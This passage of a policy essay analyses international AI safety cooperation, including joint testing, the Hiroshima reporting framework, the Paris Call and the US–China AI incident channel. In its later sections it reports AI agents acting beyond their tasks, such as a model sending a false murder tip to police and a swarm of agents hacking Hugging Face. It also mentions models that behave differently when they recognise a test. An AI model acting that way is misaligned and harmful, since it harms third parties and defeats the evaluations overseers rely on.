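Most members of the network are military allies of the United States, and Singapore and Kenya are close partners. They already trusted one another enough to share far more sensitive information than public test scores, so their cooperation cannot show that joint testing creates trust. The seismologists who practised exchanging data from the 1970s came from both sides of the Cold War, which made their work more useful when the two sides later negotiated a treaty.

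Using the same test as another government also takes much less trust than relying on its result. If Britain tested an unreleased model that Japan could not examine, Japan would show trust by accepting the British result when deciding whether to let its hospitals use the model. The stated purpose of the joint exercises was to improve testing methods, and members could test the models themselves, so none had to rely on another's result.

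Allies do not always take part either. The United States helped to lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second or third, possibly because the administration changed in January 2025. The testers still ran the harder hacking puzzles with software that the US center had published, which shows that governments can share a method without meeting.

States can also use a shared method against each other. In September 2025 the American center published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and reported that they were less capable and less secure than American ones. The US commerce secretary used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. The tests may well have been sound, but Chinese officials had little reason to be reassured by them.

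China has no single government testing institute like Britain's. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris as their country's counterpart to such institutes abroad. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under China's industry ministry. Some members test models, but the association's main role so far seems to be representing them abroad.

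Chinese experts are active in other forums. In 2023 China signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain. China and the United States each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review published in January 2025. Senior Chinese and Western scientists have gone further than their governments in unofficial meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

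These meetings help specialists understand each other's worries, and a Chinese scientist who advises the government can pass on what he has heard. But a review of published research or a joint statement does not require anyone to show an unreleased model or accept a foreigner's measurement of it. The meetings are therefore stronger evidence of shared fears among scientists in both countries than of either government's trust in the other.

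### Engineers on the same committee

American and Chinese engineers sit together on the main international committee for AI standards, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC run jointly. The committee held its first full meeting in Beijing in 2018, and the American standards institute provides its secretariat. Member countries vote on its drafts. The committee has published a common vocabulary for AI and a standard for how organisations should manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation that follows this standard must justify in writing why it has adopted or left out each control in a catalogue.

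Companies from both countries have a commercial reason to attend, because each wants the standard to match its existing practice, so they keep attending even when relations are bad. A shared vocabulary would be useful if governments began to exchange test results. But an auditor who certifies a company under the standard examines how it manages AI, so a foreign government can't learn from the certificate what the company's best model can do.

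### The Hiroshima reports

While the institutes test models themselves, the G7 group of large democracies has asked companies to describe their own precautions. It began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a questionnaire based on the code.

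The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. They covered how an organisation finds risks, how it manages them and keeps its systems secure, what it tells users, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it supports, and how it serves the public interest. The answers appear in full on a public website. The table below counts the reports on the OECD's list that were published up to 19 November 2026.

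| Country | 2025 round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Others | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The list of reporting organisations extends well beyond frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both rounds, but so did a preparatory school in South Korea, and the operator of the Paris metro joined in 2026. French organisations filed ten reports, probably in large part because France held the G7 presidency that year. The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire in Paris in May, by which time more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. They included Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI, but neither had a new report on the list by late November.

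No Chinese company has reported. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says that an organisation must be based in an OECD country, in a member of a related partnership on AI, or in a jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China appears to meet none of these conditions, so the lack of Chinese reports is not evidence that Chinese companies are secretive. The rule keeps the scheme among governments that accept the same principles, so the scheme can't show whether a rival would answer the questions.

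### What reviewers found in the answers

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, and also surveyed and interviewed people in the field. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also covered particular models, and one focused on models. A reader comparing two companies' safety tests might therefore find a policy in one report and a product description in the other.

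Many questions covered only whether an organisation did something, not how, so companies reported having people try to make their models misbehave but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned. Some of the companies with the most to report gave little detail and sent readers to their own websites, whose contents can change after publication.

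The OECD's own analysis (2025) was more positive. It found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, but it relied entirely on what they had told it. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but not whether its answers are true. They can remove an organisation from the scheme's official list of participants for giving false answers, but someone else would first have to discover them. These rules are still a little stricter than those for the biological weapons declarations, which states can leave incomplete without losing their place in the exchange.

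The questions in version 2.0 are more structured, with separate sets for model developers, application developers and users. There are also questions about agents. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consider this an improvement but point out that the questionnaire still has no questions about which AI risks an organisation faces or which precaution addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its whole risk management process without naming any risks.

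For their own study, they searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities or racing competitors at the expense of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both written about these risks at length, were not in the sample because neither was listed when the researchers drew it up. Still, the results suggest that when companies choose what to report, their reports may do little to reassure other governments, which are likely to worry more about a race or a dangerous new ability than about unfair hiring software.

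Company reports give other states only limited transparency. A Chinese official can read OpenAI's public report and learn which teams and procedures the company has. But companies write these reports mainly for customers, regulators and possible recruits. The seven sections do not cover work for armed forces, and a company can fill them in without describing its unreleased models. The company, not its government, vouches for the answers, so the US government could say it had promised nothing if they turned out to be false.

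The reports seem to help the organisations that write them. Participants told the OECD that the exercise clarified who was responsible for what, much as officials learn about their own country's laboratories when they compile a biological weapons return. Reporting can also change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 per cent, relative to European competitors, once the law required them to report the figures. But the Hiroshima questionnaire is voluntary, and nothing in it is as easy to measure or to compare from year to year as tonnes of emissions.

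### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together leaders and AI companies, many of them by video, to agree on a declaration about the safety of frontier models. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) groups its commitments under evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. It builds on earlier promises, including those that companies, among them the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

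Governments, researchers and developers promise to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They will publish their findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and create a shared public collection that could include test methods and results. The text also says that the institutes' network can help to make results comparable across countries. If signatories do this, a tester in Nairobi could see how a British institute had tested a model and repeat the test. The most worrying results would probably count as sensitive, so they would stay out of the collection.

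The promise of outside testing is weaker. In the full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), developers promise to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. A company that already lets outsiders test its models can carry on as before, and one that does not can argue that testing would be inappropriate. The developers promise more plainly to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training, but the declaration does not specify who would check that these shutdown methods work.

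Signatories recognise the value of better arrangements for sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control. They also want to agree on how to classify incidents, which participants in the 2023 OpenAI workshop could not do. But they commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and they set no deadline, list no officials to call and do not define which incidents are serious enough to report. The 1972 naval agreement was much more exact, as it specified which actions required a warning from each navy and through whom to report an incident.

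*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. It sets no common limits on risk, so two companies could test similar models, get similar results and reach opposite decisions about releasing them. Still, such limits would have been hard to settle at a single meeting. A shared format for results could be a useful step towards them if signatories start to use it.

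Sources differ on the number of signatories. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), citing the Canadian government, lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch text adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI of Japan. The declaration was open to new signatories, which may explain the extra states.

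Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign the declaration. Neither did China, Google or Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have therefore given foreign governments assurances that their own government has not endorsed. If one of these companies discovered that its model had broken into computers in several countries, it might want to warn France at once, while American officials might prefer to keep the details secret. The declaration does not settle whose preference should prevail. Because neither the United States nor China signed, they would need a separate channel to warn each other.

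## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China agreed to create an AI incident channel in September 2026, about six weeks before the Paris Call. The agreement came out of talks that began under President Biden, lapsed for about two years, and then resumed within the two countries' tariff negotiations.

### One meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the US National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

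American officials had said before the talks that they would not negotiate over US limits on technology exports. Afterwards, each government published its own account. The White House described the talks as candid and constructive, and said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two accounts revealed little about either country's AI.

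The two governments held no second round of AI talks before Biden left office in January 2025. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It never announced a suspension of the AI talks, but these had no fixed schedule and could lapse without either government deciding to end them.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, so neither can easily deny having made it.

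The statement probably didn't require either government to change its plans. The United States had already made human control part of its nuclear policy in 2022, and few leaders would want to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine. An aggressive government could therefore have agreed as readily as a peaceful one. Inspectors could not check the promise either, since it concerns each state's most secret software and procedures.

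The statement is also narrow, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the AI systems that might warn of an attack or recommend targets. Suppose such a system wrongly reported 50 incoming missiles and a president ordered retaliation within minutes. The order would comply with the statement because a human made the decision, even though the decision was based on a machine's mistake. The statement may still help inside each government, because an officer who proposed automating a launch would have to argue against the president's public position.

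### Experts who met first

Unofficial talks on AI began before the official ones. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy started a dialogue on AI and security in 2019. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it. In essays published in December 2020, they described discussions about which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how humans should supervise such weapons.

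The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had sent people to a separate series of meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, convened the meetings, and both governments knew about them. The scientists' International Dialogues on AI Safety also began in October 2023. So by the time officials met in Geneva, specialists from both countries had discussed their concerns several times.

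It is hard to show what these meetings influenced. Experts discussed human control of weapons years before the Lima statement, but American nuclear planners had reached the same position on their own. The unofficial talks did create a group of people who know the other side's arguments. Some of the most specific advice on the 2026 incident channel came from researchers at Brookings and the Tsinghua centre.

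Other meetings mix officials and private experts, a format known as Track 1.5. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) describes one that the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society held on 25 August 2026. About 40 officials, scholars and business people discussed the wider US–China relationship under the theme of "constructive strategic stability", a month before the two presidents met in Washington.

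### Back to AI in Beijing

The official talks resumed when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC during the visit that the delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two sides planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. The subject was promising because the two governments could discuss a shared threat without revealing much about their own plans.

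It is unclear how much the two governments settled on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the American list of results, covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. The South China Morning Post reported in July that the governments had agreed to new talks on AI safety, but The Straits Times wrote in September that they had discussed the idea in May without formalising it.

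The summit's main phrase, "strategic stability", was equally open to interpretation. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by it. Washington presented a set of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship. A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

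Each side also attributed the other's interest in talks to weakness. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) summarised the views of Chinese state media and commentators, who said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries in July. If each government thinks the other joined the talks out of weakness, the other's participation does little to persuade it that the other is peaceful.

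### Five days in September

Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York on 20 September. The United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Bessent presented it as a transparency measure, saying it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues.

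China's commerce ministry gave a little more detail four days later. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the eighth round of those talks. It was the first only under that mechanism, since the two countries had held their first official AI meeting in Geneva in 2024.

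Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced the results at the end. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, reproduces both official texts.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
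| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on establishing them |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two texts are similar enough to show that officials negotiated the wording. In both, the governments have agreed to set up the channel, so the announcement does not show that anyone could use it yet.

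The names differ mostly because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has proposed "super intelligence" instead. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text kept the old one. This could cause confusion later, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future AI that far surpasses people. An official who read "SI incident" in that sense might conclude that a failure of an ordinary model did not count.

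CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed at the summit to speed up work on older channels for military crisis communications, the subject of the officers' meeting in Washington in early November. Neither government has explained how the AI channel would relate to the military ones. A drone malfunction near Taiwan could fall under both, and senior officers would want to know which to use.

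### The exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent described the plan in a speech in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said it would include a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. The testing exchange would go further than the joint exercises among American allies because it would include a rival.

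By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the November exchange had taken place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue. The governments may count part of that summit as the exchange, but the presidents talked for about an hour and also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time for methods of testing AI models. Alternatively, specialists may have met without publicity.

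Speakers at a Brookings event on 6 October said they hoped November would lead to a regular, structured dialogue and a channel for communicating about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Neither government has published a schedule for the dialogue or announced that the channel is working.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI and called it a major achievement of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three slightly different versions of his statement. He said first that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

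Requiring a human order for any military decision would be quite a different promise from requiring one only for major operations. If a warship's computer detected a missile twelve seconds from impact and fired at it without waiting for an order, that would break the first promise but not the second. The second would also allow a swarm of drones to choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack.

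Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions or report that Trump agreed to Xi's call for human control. China does not appear to have publicly confirmed Bessent's version since.

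Bessent's account may still be accurate. Presidents often say things in private that their staff leave out of public summaries, and Xi's general remark is consistent with what Bessent described. But a commitment that only one side reports is much weaker than the Lima statement, which both sides published. If a Chinese autonomous weapon started a battle, Beijing could deny having made the commitment.

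EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the wider summit in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. A channel for warnings suits that position because it does not limit what either country builds.

### What the channel still lacks

The day after the announcement, Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what a notification would contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported much the same on 17 November, and added that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

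Each of these gaps could make a warning useless. If the US Treasury and the Chinese office that handles trade run the channel, the person who answers at night may not know what a model evaluation is. The governments have not announced regular test messages like those on the Moscow–Washington hotline.

The threshold is harder to settle. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of "serious incidents". The sender has to judge how serious an incident is, but the danger depends partly on how it looks to the receiver. An American company might regard a stray login attempt on a Chinese website as trivial because it knows the attempt came from a test that went wrong. If the website belonged to a power company, Chinese engineers could see the same attempt as preparation for sabotage.

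A low threshold could also produce too many alerts. Suppose American companies found 500 unintended actions on Chinese systems in a year, five of which could be mistaken for attacks. If Washington reported all 500 as they came in, Chinese officials might soon read the alerts as carelessly as most governments read one another's biological weapons returns. The two countries could instead send immediate alerts for anything that touched a government, a power grid or an army, and a monthly list of the rest. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, recommends in Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, agreeing in advance on how to classify incidents.

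The governments have also not said what the receiver may do with a warning. If a country admits that its AI broke into a foreign network, the other could use the admission in a press conference, in a lawsuit or to justify new sanctions. The US government has already used its own tests of DeepSeek's models to warn buyers away from Chinese AI. Officials in both countries will hesitate to send an honest alert without some assurance that the other side will keep it confidential, at least for a time.

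### A false tip to the police

A case from 2026 shows how little time there may be for a warning to be useful. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October as one of several unintended actions on real websites that it had found in its tests and internal use of Claude. The website marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune, the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

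Both the company and the police were American, so there was nothing to tell China. There might have been if the model had sent the same tip to the police in Shanghai.

| Stage | What Anthropic knew | What Washington could have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| July: the model sends the tip | Nothing | Nothing |
| About two months later: Anthropic finds it | The time, the website and the text of the tip | All of this, and that no person had meant to send it |
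| 9 October: Anthropic publishes its findings | The same, with the results of its investigation | Little that Beijing could not read for itself |

The speed of the channel would have made no difference for the first two months, because no one had noticed the incident. Monitoring inside the company therefore matters more than the connection between the capitals. The channel could have helped only between discovery and publication, and only if Anthropic had told the US government promptly. The September texts describe an arrangement between governments and do not mention companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who spoke to Lim and Kok for the same article, supports a notification mechanism. The article also names private-sector involvement as a missing element.

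The message could have been short, and nothing in it would have helped China build a better model. It would have given the time of the submission, the address of the website and the false text, so that Chinese police could delete the text. It could also have said that the developer had stopped the activity, as Anthropic did when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

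Chinese police could have checked part of the message against their own server's records. A match would have shown that the event happened as described, but not that it was an accident. To prove that, Anthropic might have had to share the instructions it gave the model and a record of the model's actions, which could reveal how the company tests its systems. It would be sensible for the sender to leave these out of the first alert and offer them if the receiver asked.

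Timing would also have affected whether China believed the explanation. Suppose Chinese officials had found the tip first, traced it to an American company and thought it equally likely to be a deliberate provocation or an accident. If they complained, the United States would call it an accident in either case, so the denial would leave the probability of an accident at 50 per cent. An American warning that came before they had noticed anything would be more convincing, because a government running a secret operation would seldom expose it. If Washington would send an early warning after 60 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of deliberate acts, the probability of an accident would rise to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92 per cent. By failing to notice the tip for two months, the United States would have lost its best chance of being believed.

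A false murder tip is a minor matter, and neither government would have to report it if the requirement covered only threats to national security. Lim and Kok mention a more serious incident from the same month, in which a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers around the world, including Chinese companies, share AI models. If those companies had found signs that American software had tampered with their files, they might well have suspected the US government. An early alert could have told them which files to check.

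### Arguments for talking

Some former American officials value the dialogue mainly for what it would teach the United States. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who said talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI. She also asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

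This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would worry a Chinese delegate. If American officials treat the meetings as a way to find weaknesses, Chinese officials have a good reason to send diplomats who know little about the technology. Both sides would then learn less from the talks. The argument is stronger for facts that both sides can safely share, such as how they keep a model from reaching the internet during testing.

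Sun told Lim and Kok that the channel would not require the two countries to trust each other first, because it rests on the recognition that both are vulnerable. Named contacts and emergency procedures could help establish facts and intentions in the first hours of a crisis, when a miscalculation is most dangerous. The police example supports his argument, although those first hours may have passed before anyone knows about the incident.

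Several Americans have suggested modest ways to start. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at the October Brookings event, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. They could, for example, go through the Philadelphia case together and discuss what each government would have wanted to be told. Neither side would have to disclose anything new, and the exercise would show where their ideas of a serious incident differ.

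Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants technical specialists to hold exchanges on subjects such as tests for the loss of human control and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Testers in the American allies' network have also encountered models that do this. It is a good subject for rivals to discuss because learning to detect such behaviour makes one country safer without weakening the other.

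Chan also thinks official talks matter because they show Chinese institutions that their leaders approve of such exchanges. A scientist at a Chinese state laboratory may hesitate to describe a failed safety test to Americans at an unofficial meeting. With the leaders' permission, the scientist can say more, though probably only what the authorities have cleared.

At the same event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubted that arms control was a suitable model at this stage. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He considered standards, principles and guidelines a more realistic subject.

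### Arguments that the channel is cheap

In September the two governments agreed to talk and to set up a line of communication. Neither gave up anything valuable, and a state that planned to use AI against the other could have agreed to both measures. Neither government has publicly reported sending an alert, so there is no evidence yet that the channel has changed anyone's behaviour.

But a government has more to lose by using the channel than by agreeing to it. The first country to report that one of its best models has broken into the other's network will be embarrassed and may reveal a weakness in its safeguards. Such a report would therefore be better evidence of good faith than the agreement to accept reports.

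Past experience suggests that China may not answer a hotline call. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Hotlines are meant for such accidents, and China had strong reasons to doubt that the bombing was one. China has since suspended naval talks and refused a call between defence ministers to show its displeasure.

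The AI dialogue is tied to trade talks, which could make it sturdier or more fragile. Both presidents want trade deals, so they have a reason to keep the wider process going. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But their tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed and He Lifeng stopped meeting Bessent, the AI dialogue could stop too, even though the danger of an accident would be greater. A separate office of specialists on each side would be less exposed to a breakdown in trade talks.

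### Talks beside chip controls

The rivalry over AI intensified while the two governments were arranging to talk. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which the White House accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the alert system, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models through distillation (training one model on another's answers). China called the accusation groundless.

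On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also covered data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. After the summit, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Chinese officials have reason to give US chip controls more weight than the dialogue. The controls cost American companies sales, and a government would hardly accept that loss unless it really wanted to slow China down. They also affect what each side is willing to show in the dialogue. China Daily's report on the Brookings event cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores in early October, down from 9 per cent in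 May. With the gap this small, Washington may fear that even exchanging testing methods could help China close it.

Still, Xi did not cancel the summit over the new chip rules, and while there he called for more coordination on AI risks. This is slight evidence that China will keep talking under pressure, though Xi was hosting a regional summit and had other reasons to receive Trump. The two policies are also compatible in principle. The American and Soviet navies kept exchanging complaints while both countries built more warships. A Chinese official certain that Washington wants to hold China back can still believe a warning about one runaway model, particularly if it arrives before China has found the damage.
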